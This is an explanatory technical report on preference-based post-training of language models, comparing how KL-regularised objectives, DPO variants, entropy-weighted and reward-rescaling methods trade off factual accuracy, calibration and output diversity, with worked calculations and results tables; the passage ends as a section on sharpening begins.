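# Can one preference objective serve factual accuracy and open-ended helpfulness at once?

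## What is a preference objective, and what would it mean for one to serve both aims?

A preference objective is the quantity that developers maximise when they tune a language model on judgements of its answers. Developers first train the model to predict text from a large collection of documents, which gives it a broad stock of facts and styles along with the documents' errors. Then, in post-training, they raise the probability of answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, illustrate why the first stage is not enough: a model should carry the information that half of all people believe some misconception, but nobody wants it to assert the misconception in half of its replies.

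Post-training has to cover both requests with one right answer, such as "In which year did X happen?", and requests with many good answers, such as "Write a story about a doctor." A person who asks for the story twice would probably like two different stories.

The same mathematics applies to both prompts. A language model assigns probabilities to text, as Lambert puts it in *Lecture 1* of his online course on post-training. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so two tokens at 0.5 and 0.4 make a two-token answer with probability 0.2. For any prompt, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over complete answers, and each reply is a draw from it. On the year question it might put 0.5 on 1912, 0.3 on 1913 and 0.2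 on 1911, whereas on the story prompt it spreads its probability over an enormous number of texts.

### From comparisons to a reward

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal answer, so developers collect comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give a real pair from PRISM, a public dataset. Two models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The human rater preferred the second answer.

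A reward model turns many such pairs into scores. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the output layer with one that returns a single number, r, for a prompt and an answer. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

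The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes no predicted choice. The comparisons can therefore determine how far apart two stories or two dates should score, but not whether a good story should score higher than a correct date.

Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of the same course, lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among the things the single number compresses. The PRISM rater may have rewarded the right name, the caution or the fuller sentence, and the label does not record which. The number also doesn't show why raters disagree. If 60% of raters prefer one answer, the Bradley-Terry model fits a gap of about 0.4 between the two answers' scores, whether the other 40% have different taste in stories or have got a date wrong. Disagreement is common. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and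 Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, cite a 37% disagreement rate between raters in one widely used preference dataset.

For some prompts, developers can replace human raters with a verifiable reward, which comes from a program that checks the answer. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines this reward as 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise. It suits mathematics problems with known solutions and code with tests, and it would suit the year question, but nobody has a comparable check for the story. Lambert says developers use preferences "when there is no right answer", although he adds that they also build preference pairs from a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem.

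### The reward minus a penalty

Given a reward, developers could simply train the model to score as highly as possible. That tends to go wrong, because the reward model is reliable only on answers like those it was fitted to, and a model that drifts far enough will find answers that score well and read badly. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy from before this training step. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The version used here, called reverse KL, is the average, over answers drawn from π, of the logarithm of the ratio of π's probability to π_ref's. Forward KL averages over answers from π_ref instead and penalises different changes. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes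 reverse KL as the default choice, and the online textbook behind Lambert's course, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that most implementations still use a KL penalty as of 2026.

The weight β sets the regularisation strength, which is how strongly the penalty keeps the model near the reference. A small β lets the reward dominate. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range at 0.01 to 0.1. Practice varies more with verifiable rewards. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) note in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* that some recent methods drop the penalty altogether to allow larger changes. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is meant not only to protect against a faulty reward model but also to preserve variety and stop the model from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

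Reinforcement learning is the older way to maximise this quantity. The model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts probability in small steps toward the answers that scored well. The process is computationally demanding because it needs fresh answers throughout training and several networks in memory.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the best π for a given reward has a known formula, and they solve that formula for the reward:

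r(answer) = β × log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term would be very hard to compute, but it cancels because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt. The resulting formula predicts human choices in terms of the two language models alone, and training can fit it to a fixed set of answer pairs as an ordinary classification problem. If β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other, the implied reward gap is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14. This predicts that the preferred answer wins 53% of the time.

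DPO's equivalence with reinforcement learning holds under ideal conditions. Liu and colleagues point out that the two methods can reach different solutions when data is limited or the model cannot represent the best solution. DPO also still assumes that one number per answer explains every choice.

### Sharpening and smoothing

Sharpening moves probability onto a few outputs that are already likely or highly rated. The three years in the earlier example had probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Squaring each one and dividing by the total, so that they sum to one again, gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. This raises the highest probability and lowers the others without changing their order. Smoothing keeps or restores probability on several acceptable outputs. Using an exponent of one half instead of two smooths the original probabilities to about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26.

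*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) formally defines sharpening as any process that tilts a model toward responses that score higher on some measure of the model's own certainty. The simplest version raises probabilities to a power. Sharpening describes much of what post-training on human preferences does, but not all of it, because such training can also favour an answer that was unlikely at first.

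Squaring raises the chance of a correct reply to the year question from 0.5 to 0.66 if the right year is 1912, but lowers it from 0.3 to 0.24 if the right year is 1913. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, that a little more sharpening raises accuracy on a question exactly when the correct responses have a higher average log-probability than the incorrect ones. If the same three probabilities belong instead to three equally good stories, squaring makes no reply better and lowers the chance that two readers receive different stories from 0.62 to 0.50.

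The exponent here applies to whole answers, whereas the familiar "temperature" setting applies an exponent to each next token, and the effects differ. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, give an example with two-token answers. One answer begins with a and has weight 0.40, and two begin with b and have weight 0.25 each. Squaring the weights of whole answers favours starting with a, by 0.16 to 0.125. Squaring the combined weight of each first token favours b, by 0.25 to 0.16. This matters in practice for stories, where Slocum and colleagues found that a high token-level temperature produced more variety but also strings of non-words, while smoothing over whole answers did much less damage to the text.

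### Measuring the effects

Calibration is agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a calibrated model that makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 and gets 80 of them right. Sharpening can make a model less calibrated without changing which answer comes first. Suppose a model answers many questions about years, and its leading answer has probability 0.5 and is right half the time. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the leading answer's probability to 0.66, but it is still right only half the time.

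Expected calibration error (ECE) combines such gaps into one number. It groups answers by similar confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages these differences, weighted by group size. If 60 answers have confidence 0.9 and 45 of them are right, the gap in that group is 0.15. If another 40 have confidence 0.6 and 24 are right, the gap is zero. The first group contains 60% of the answers, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.09. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0. Guo and colleagues use intervals of equal width, whereas *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses groups with equal numbers of answers, so ECE figures from different papers are not always comparable.

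Output diversity is how much several answers to the same prompt differ, in wording or in meaning. The 0.62 above is a crude measure of it. Real stories almost never repeat word for word, so researchers compare their features instead. Slocum and colleagues generated 100 stories per method and counted features such as the doctor's name and gender.

For prompts with a checkable answer, pass@1 is the chance that one sample is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is. If the samples are independent, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − pass@1)^k, as given in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). A model that solves a problem 20% of the time therefore has a pass@10 of about 0.89 on that problem. Pass@k can distinguish models with the same average pass@1. One model might solve every problem in a set 20% of the time, while another always solves a fifth of the problems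 and never solves the rest. Both have an average pass@1 of 0.2, but only the first model's average pass@k rises with k.

### Two kinds of helpfulness, four kinds of "one objective"

Open-ended helpfulness can mean that a single response is good, or that many responses to the same prompt are varied. A model can easily give good responses that are all alike. Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close family member. Both samples they print are fluent, and both are about a Dr. Amelia and her ailing father. Most helpfulness benchmarks compare one response at a time with a rival's, so a judge would have no reason to mark either story down. Different models may even produce similar responses. Lambert shows two poems about an optimistic goldfish, from models made by different companies, and both call the fish "bright and bold". That is only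 an anecdote, but a preference label on that pair would not record the similarity.

An objective that served both aims would therefore have to produce correct dates with honest confidence, and stories that are good one by one and different from each other. "One objective" is no clearer a phrase than "helpfulness", and an approach can qualify in some of these senses while failing in others:

- One scalar loss. Developers add up everything they care about, for instance a score for correctness and a score for style, and train on the total.
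- One divergence and one β for all prompts. This is a stricter demand. Matrenok and colleagues keep a single loss but let β vary with how often the reference model already solves the prompt. Xiao and colleagues offer some evidence that a uniform setting costs accuracy, though they sharpened at the moment of sampling and did no training. On 20 mathematics problems, the best common exponent fell 0.13 short, on average, of the best exponent for each problem. Part of that shortfall is probably luck, since picking the best of five measured accuracies favours overestimates.
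- One training run. The ordinary pipeline already has a stage of imitation before the stage of preferences, so the live question is whether facts and stories can share the preference stage or need separate ones.
- One final model. Developers may use as many losses and stages as they like, provided that users get a single set of weights. Only separate models for facts and for fiction, with a switch in front of them, would fail this test.

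The standard objective meets the strictest of these demands, and its form does not rule out serving both aims. It is an average over prompts, so the same model can concentrate its probability on one year when a prompt asks for a date and spread it over many stories when a prompt asks for fiction. How far it does either depends on the reward gaps among the answers to each prompt and on β, which is the same for all prompts.

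## Why does the standard objective sharpen, and does another divergence prevent it?

Under the standard objective, the optimal model multiplies each answer's reference probability by an exponential function of the answer's reward. At the usual values of β, this exponential is so steep that modest differences in reward become very large differences in probability.

### The optimum

Take a single prompt and let y stand for an answer. Construct a distribution G from the reference model:

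G(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here exp(x) means e^x, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log G(y) − β log π_ref(y) + β log Z. If this expression replaces the reward in the objective, which is the average reward minus β × KL(π ‖ π_ref), the terms containing π_ref cancel:

objective = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ G)

The first term is the same for every π. KL is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when π equals G. This is the formula that DPO starts from. Z cancels in the odds between two answers:

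G(A) / G(B) = π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Slocum and colleagues apply this to a split among raters. If 80% prefer answer A and 20% prefer B, the Bradley-Terry model fits a reward gap of log 4, or about 1.39. Dividing that gap by a β of 0.1 and exponentiating gives 4 to the 10th power, or about a million. If the reference model assigned A and B equal probability, the tuned model produces A 99.9999% of the time. A β of 0.1 raises the raters' odds to the 10th power, and a β of 0.01 raises them to the 100th. Even a 60/40 split becomes about 98/2 at β = 0.1, and 55/45 becomes 88/12.

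The result also holds for longer lists of answers if a single scale of rewards fits the raters' choices. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and the other three options get 20%, 15% and 10%. If the reference model gives all four options equal probability and β is 0.1, more than 99.99% of the trained model's replies would favor a higher minimum wage.

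Whether this sharpening is a fault depends on why the raters disagree. If the 20% misremembered a date, the 10th power works like a majority vote and removes their error. Slocum and colleagues accept that some overweighting of the majority helps when disagreement is random noise. But if the 20% preferred a different ending to a story, the 10th power removes that ending even though it wasn't an error.

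The effect can be larger still when rewards are not fitted to votes. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) consider two answers whose rewards differ by only 0.1, with β set to 0.001, a value they describe as common. The higher-reward answer becomes more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because the optimum gives a non-zero probability to every answer that the reference model could produce. The mathematics is right, but a non-zero probability can still be tiny. In the 80/20 example, a user would have to ask about a million times, on average, to see the minority's answer once.

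A larger β does not solve the problem cleanly either, because it moves the model back toward the answers that were likely under the reference model. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, two good answers have rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and the reference model gives the first about 6.7 times the probability of the second. The formula gives the two answers equal probability only at a β of about 0.13, and in the simulation the preference did switch between 0.15 and 0.10. A pair with a different reward gap or different reference odds would need a different β.

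### Equal rewards keep old imbalances

When two answers have the same reward, the exponential factor is 1, so the odds between them stay the same as in the reference model at every β, even if those odds are 9:1. Ties like this occur constantly with verifiable rewards, because every correct answer scores 1.

Suppose the reference model solves a problem by a common method 45% of the time and by a rare method 5% of the time, and fails the other 50%. At a β of 0.1, the optimal policy fails about 0.005% of the time and uses the common method about 90% of the time and the rare one about 10%. Lowering β further would remove the remaining failures but leave the rare method at about 10%. The reference model's imbalance can be far greater than 9:1 when answers are long, because the probability of a long answer is a product of hundreds of token probabilities.

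The optimum does not sharpen the distribution among equally rewarded answers, but real training runs often do. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to output 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number. Most settled on 1, which the original model favoured, and the optimum could account for those runs if the original preference was strong enough. It cannot account for the runs that settled on 2, so something in the training process must also contribute.

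Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. They study idealised training that follows the slope of the average reward, with no sampling noise. Write p for the current probability of an answer and a for its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average reward. The log-odds between answers A and B then change at the rate

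p(A) × a(A) − p(B) × a(B)

In the example with two methods, the average reward starts at 0.5, so each correct method has an advantage of 0.5. Each method's push is its probability times this advantage, which is 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225 for the common method and 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 for the rare one. The common method therefore gains more probability even though both earn the same reward, and this gain makes its next push larger.

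Sinha and colleagues' equation does not support their conclusion that collapse is inevitable whatever the regularisation. If only equally rewarded answers remain, every advantage is zero and the odds between them stop changing, so the drift requires that the model still produce some worse answers. The equation also omits the KL penalty. With the penalty, the optimum keeps the reference model's odds, and training pulls the model back toward them, though only weakly when β is small. Without it, there is no such pull. Every distribution over the correct answers earns the same score, and the path of training determines which one the model ends up with.

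The network itself may also cause sharpening. The derivation assumes that the model can match G exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that cannot represent the ideal target, which is the reference model with all invalid outputs removed and the odds among valid ones intact. At a small β, the best reachable model is then the one with the highest share of valid outputs, which tends to repeat a few safe ones. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that reinforcement learning makes the model concentrate on some high-probability regions of its target, because the distance from π to G in the objective as rewritten above is a reverse KL. However, limited capacity is a poor explanation for the integer task, because the same network learned to produce both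 numbers once GX-Chen and colleagues changed the reward.

### Forward and reverse KL

Reverse KL averages over answers from the model in training, so an answer that the model never gives contributes nothing to the average, and dropping it adds only a small penalty. If the reference model splits its replies equally between two answers and the tuned model drops one completely, the reverse KL is log 2, or about 0.69. At a β of 0.1, the penalty is 0.07 units of reward.

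Forward KL averages over the reference model's answers, so the abandoned answer still gets half the weight, and the log ratio of its old to new probability is infinite. If the tuned model instead keeps the answer at 0.005%, the forward KL is about 4.3, six times the largest reverse KL possible in this example.

Researchers therefore call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering", where a mode is a peak in a distribution. The textbook example is fitting one bell curve to a target with two peaks. Minimising reverse KL places the curve over one peak, while minimising forward KL spreads it across both peaks and the valley between them.

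Wang and colleagues built f-DPO on this intuition in 2023. An f-divergence averages a convex function f of the ratio between two probabilities. Both KL divergences belong to this family, as does the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, which is symmetric and behaves like a compromise between them. f-DPO changes the reward implied by the model to β × f′(π/π_ref) plus a constant, where f′ is the derivative of f, and keeps the rest of DPO the same.

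They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and sampled 25 responses to each test prompt:

| Penalty in f-DPO | Accuracy on preference pairs | Entropy of responses | Distinct two-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.210 |

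Forward KL gave the most varied responses, but its accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. JS kept nearly all the accuracy but gained little variety. The comparison confounds the direction of the KL with its strength, because forward KL can be a much heavier penalty at the same β, as the two-answer example shows. Part of the lost accuracy may therefore be because the model learned less from the preferences.

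Wang and colleagues also prove that a small divergence between two models limits the difference in their ECE. For KL, the limit is the average of 2√(2 × KL). This exceeds 1, the largest ECE possible, once the KL passes 0.125, so the theorem is informative only for models that differ very little. Their experiments are more useful, and show that ECE rose during training and that a larger β slowed the rise.

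A divergence can also enter preference training as the distance between the model and its target. In *f-PO*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2025) vary that distance and keep the target fixed. They prove that with unlimited capacity and perfect optimisation, every choice of divergence leads to the same model, the G derived above. DPO is a special case. Its loss is a forward KL in this report's terms, because it averages over the target's choices (Han and colleagues use the opposite labels). Forward KL is mass-covering, but minimising it against a sharp target still produces a sharp model. With a divergence between forward and reverse KL, f-PO reached a 45.3% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, which suggests that the choice matters in real, imperfect training even though it doesn't change the optimum.

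### What a forward-KL penalty does to the optimum

Changing the penalty does change the target, though not in the way its nickname suggests. For forward KL, f′(u) is −1/u, so the implied reward in f-DPO is a constant minus β × π_ref/π. Calling the constant Λ and solving for π gives the optimum that GX-Chen and colleagues derive:

G_fwd(y) = β × π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Λ is the only number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The formula divides by the distance between each reward and Λ instead of using an exponential.

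Suppose two answers have rewards of 1 and 0 and equal reference odds, and β is 0.1. Under reverse KL, the worse answer keeps 1/(1 + e^10), or about 0.005%. Under forward KL, Λ must satisfy 0.05/(Λ − 1) + 0.05/Λ = 1. This rearranges to Λ² − 1.1Λ + 0.05 = 0, whose solution above 1 is about 1.0525. The worse answer keeps 0.05/1.0525, or about 4.8%. The same calculation at other values of β gives:

| β | Worse answer under reverse KL | Worse answer under forward KL |
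|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 4.8% |
| 0.01 | effectively 0 | 0.5% |

The two penalties hardly differ at a large β. At a small β, the worse answer's share shrinks roughly in proportion to β under forward KL instead of exponentially, but the better answer still has 99.5% at β = 0.01. Equally rewarded answers have the same denominator, so they keep their reference odds under forward KL too, and a 9:1 imbalance stays 9:1. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that coverage depends mainly on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities, and much less on the type of KL. They add that the mode-seeking and mass-covering labels describe models too simple to match their target, such as a single bell curve, and that a flexible enough model reaches the target with either type of KL.

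The 4.8% helps variety if the two answers are stories, because the less popular one survives, but if they are years, the model gives the wrong year about once in 21 replies. A forward-KL penalty keeps the model producing whatever the reference model produced, including its errors. This fits a result in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), where reverse KL outperformed forward KL in training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The paper's likely explanation is that forward KL keeps the outputs more random than is useful for mathematical reasoning.

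### Separate weights for variety and for the reference model

The reverse-KL penalty combines two quantities:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) − H(π, π_ref)

H(π) is entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability widely. H(π, π_ref) is cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives answers that the reference model would rarely give. The standard objective rewards the first and penalises the second with the same weight, β. Soft Preference Learning (SPL), the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives entropy a weight of its own, α:

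average reward + α × H(π) − β × H(π, π_ref)

The optimum becomes π_ref(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α), rescaled to sum to 1. Setting α equal to β recovers the standard objective. Raising α above β acts like applying a temperature of α/β to whole answers.

With β at 0.1 and α at 0.2, the 80/20 split produces odds of 4 to the 5th power, about 1,000 to 1, instead of a million to 1. The model returns to 80/20 only at α = 1. SPL also softens imbalances among equally rewarded answers. At α = 0.2 the reference probabilities get an exponent of one half, so 9:1 becomes 3:1. But the exponent applies equally to text that is rare because it is bad. At α = 1 and β = 0.1, a text that the reference model makes a billion times less likely than another becomes only about 8 times less likely, before rewards are counted. This may be one reason Slocum and colleagues got the best results well below α = 1. They suggest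 noise in the preference labels as a cause.

Their first experiment trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on the same Anthropic preference data that Wang and colleagues used, then sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They plotted three measures of diversity (distance between text embeddings, logical disagreement and variety of content) against three measures of quality (win rate on a chatbot benchmark, score from a separate reward model and likelihood under the reference model). SPL beat DPO with an ordinary token-level temperature on all nine combinations. On six of the nine, it also beat DPO with each of the sampling rules that cut off unlikely tokens.

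Quality still fell as α rose. SPL's outputs at high settings stayed mostly readable, but readable text can still be false. One printed sample at α/β = 2 attributes a barely coherent sentence to Frantz Fanon's *Black Skin, White Masks* and gives a page number. None of the three quality measures directly tests whether such a quotation exists.

The second experiment asked whether variety helps with hard mathematics when the model has many attempts. Slocum and colleagues trained another Mistral-7B model on a broader preference dataset and measured pass@k with up to 128 solutions per problem. The results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, were:

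| GSM8K problems | Samples | DPO | DPO, token temperature 1.1 | SPL, α/β = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 34.2% | 26.4% | 24.3% |
| Easy | 128 | 98.8% | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| Medium | 1 | 9.0% | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| Medium | 128 | 85.3% | 80.2% | 81.1% |
| Hard | 1 | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Hard | 128 | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% |

The gain of nearly 10 points on hard problems comes from more varied solutions. Between 30% and 40% of DPO's 128 solutions repeated an earlier one, and SPL found 17% more unique solutions on GSM8K. But SPL also lowers the chance that a single attempt at an easy problem is correct, from 34% to 24%. The gain is also sensitive to the choice of α. At α/β = 1.2, SPL solved 43.1% of the hard GSM8K problems, fewer than plain DPO. On the hard part of MATH, a set of competition problems, 1.2 was the best setting, and SPL solved 31.9% to DPO's 28.0%. When Slocum and colleagues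 added min-p sampling to each method, which discards tokens much less likely than the top one, DPO did best on hard GSM8K and SPL on hard MATH.

The third test of SPL measured calibration on two multiple-choice benchmarks, TruthfulQA and MMLU, using the probabilities of the letters A to D. DPO had a higher ECE than the model it started from. With SPL, ECE fell as α/β rose, eventually below that of the starting model. Accuracy stayed about the same, and improved a little at settings slightly above 1. This is the best evidence that one change can help both aims, though answering with a single letter is an easy case. Slocum and colleagues note that an ordinary token temperature also works well for answers this short.

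### Higher rewards for rare good answers

A different remedy leaves the penalty alone and changes the rewards, so that all good answers have equal probability at the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues call their version Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). In each batch, it takes the answers whose reward is above a threshold and picks the one with the highest reference probability as an anchor, z. Every good answer y then receives the reward

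r(z) + β × (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

Answers below the threshold keep their ordinary reward. In the 9:1 case, with β = 0.1, the rarer answer gets a bonus of 0.1 × log 9, or 0.22. The exponential turns this into a factor of 9, which exactly cancels the imbalance.

On the integer task, many MARA runs learned to produce 1 and 2 about equally often, in the correct format. GX-Chen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model, on creative questions, using a learned reward model. Their baselines were the untrained model and two standard reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and RLOO. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each relative to the group.

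| Model | Reward from a second reward model | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA scored higher than both methods on a reward model it had not trained against. It also produced more distinct kinds of answer, although standard errors of about 0.25 on that count make the smaller differences uncertain. Its semantic diversity, measured from text embeddings, was lower than the untrained model's and no higher than GRPO's, and its training reward was slightly lower than RLOO's. In a drug-design test, MARA found somewhat more high-scoring molecules than the baseline (6,834 against 6,569 at one threshold), but they fell into fewer structurally distinct groups (59 against 67).

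MARA's weak point is its threshold. A checker can ensure that only correct answers pass in mathematics, but for open questions GX-Chen and colleagues use a reward model to select the top share of each batch. MARA then treats every answer above the threshold as equally good. If a fluent answer with a false date scored well enough to pass, it would get a larger bonus the less likely the reference model was to produce it. Among high-scoring answers, MARA therefore cancels the KL penalty's protection against faulty rewards.

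Sinha and colleagues rescale rewards differently. Their method, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the frequency of that outcome within the sampled group, which removes the factor p from their equation. Training then converges to a policy in which each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. They tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark where a finite set of hypotheses fits the given data, and measured the share of valid hypotheses each model found. Compared with GRPO, the share rose from 16% to 44% in causal inference, from 32% to 90% in reconstructing three-dimensional shapes, and from 10% to 61% on Boolean problems.

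These are large gains, but the method needs outcomes that repeat. In a group of 16 different stories, every story has a frequency of 1/16, so dividing by it changes nothing unless someone first decides which stories count as the same. The frequencies are also noisy in small groups. On causal inference, the share found ranged from 18% to 44%, depending on the group size and the limit Sinha and colleagues place on the rescaling. When rewards are graded, an answer with half the reward keeps half the probability of the best one, which is high for an answer that gives a wrong date.

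### Forward KL on problems the model already solves

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, propose DPH-RL, a method for training with verifiable rewards that applies a mass-covering divergence to only some problems. Before training, the reference model attempts each problem eight times. Problems that it solves at least six times (seven for a stronger model) go into a "near-perfect" set. On these, training applies only a forward-KL or JS loss, computed on the reference model's stored correct answers. On all other problems, training maximises the reward with no divergence penalty. The strength of regularisation therefore depends on the prompt, an idea that others have developed further.

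With forward KL, the loss on a stored answer is the negative log of the probability the model gives it, up to a constant. Minimising this loss amounts to training again on the old correct answers. Because the checker has removed the wrong ones, this avoids the problem with the 4.8%, where the penalty also preserved errors.

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries using the Bird dataset. They also tested it on Spider, a different set of database questions, and on mathematics. Greedy accuracy is the accuracy of a single answer built from the most likely token at each step. The mathematics column shows the average pass@k score over six benchmarks.

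| Training | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, greedy | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-RL, JS | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |
| DPH-RL, JS on all problems | 57.4 | 76.6 | 71.8 | 90.3 | not reported |

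Forward and reverse KL are nearly tied on the training task, but on other tasks the DPH-RL models kept abilities that the reverse-KL model lost. The divergence itself seems to explain part of this difference. Li and colleagues also ran DPH-RL with divergences between the two KLs, and pass@16 on Spider rose steadily, from 80.1 to 83.6, as the divergence moved closer to forward KL. Rehearsal probably explains part of it too, since the ordinary reverse-KL run had no stored answers to train on.

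Lambert's textbook seems to argue the opposite, that reverse KL preserves old knowledge better than forward KL. But it compares reinforcement learning with supervised training on new examples, where forward KL makes the model cover the new data and moves probability away from the old. In DPH-RL, forward KL instead makes the model cover the old model's own answers.

The last row of the table shows a tradeoff between coverage and greedy accuracy. When Li and colleagues applied the divergence loss to every problem, pass@16 on Bird rose above the untrained model's, but greedy accuracy fell below GRPO's. With the restricted loss, greedy accuracy was higher, but pass@16 on both database tasks stayed below the untrained model's. DPH-RL also depends on a checker and on a reference model that already solves a fair share of the problems. For a story prompt, no program can choose which of the reference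 model's answers to rehearse.

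## Does sharpening make answers more accurate, and what does it do to calibration?

Sharpening makes a model more accurate on questions where its most probable answer is right, and less accurate where that answer is wrong. It raises confidence in both cases, so it can improve average accuracy while worsening calibration.

Suppose a model faces two questions. On question A, the right answer has probability 0.4 and three wrong answers have 0.2 each. On question B, the right answer has 0.3, and two wrong answers have 0.5 and 0.2. Raising these probabilities to a power and rescaling them gives the figures below, where confidence means the probability of the most likely answer.

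| Exponent | Chance of a right answer to A | Chance of a right answer to B | Average accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no sharpening) | 40% | 30% | 35% | 45% |
| 2 | 57% | 24% | 40% | 61% |
| Very large (full sharpening) | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

The most probable answer is right on A and wrong on B at every exponent, so its accuracy stays at 50%. Average confidence rises from 5 points below that accuracy to 50 points above it. The accuracy of sampled answers rises from 35% to 50% but cannot go higher, because sharpening never changes which answer is most probable. A user could get the same 50% from the original model by always taking its most probable answer.

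On question B, the original model gives the right answer three times in ten, so ten attempts have a 97% chance of including it. The fully sharpened model never gives it. Sharpening therefore reinforces the answer the model already favours, whether that answer is right or wrong.

A verifiable reward can do better because it can raise the probability of a correct answer that wasn't already the most likely one. If the right answer to B gets a reward of 1, the others get 0, and β is 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the right answer's odds by e^10. Its probability rises from 30% to about 99.99%, and near-certainty is then justified. But this holds only for questions in the training set. On a new question, the model may be just as confident without a checker to verify its answer.

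### Sharpening alone against a task reward

Some researchers suspect that reinforcement learning improves reasoning mainly by sharpening. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) tested this by training the same models with two different rewards and no KL penalty. The task reward depends on whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. The sharpening reward is the log-probability that the original model assigns to the response, so it carries no information about correctness.

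They also tried two methods that sharpen without training. Beam search builds several candidate answers in parallel and keeps the most probable. Power sampling, from Karan and Du, draws whole answers from the model's distribution raised to a power.

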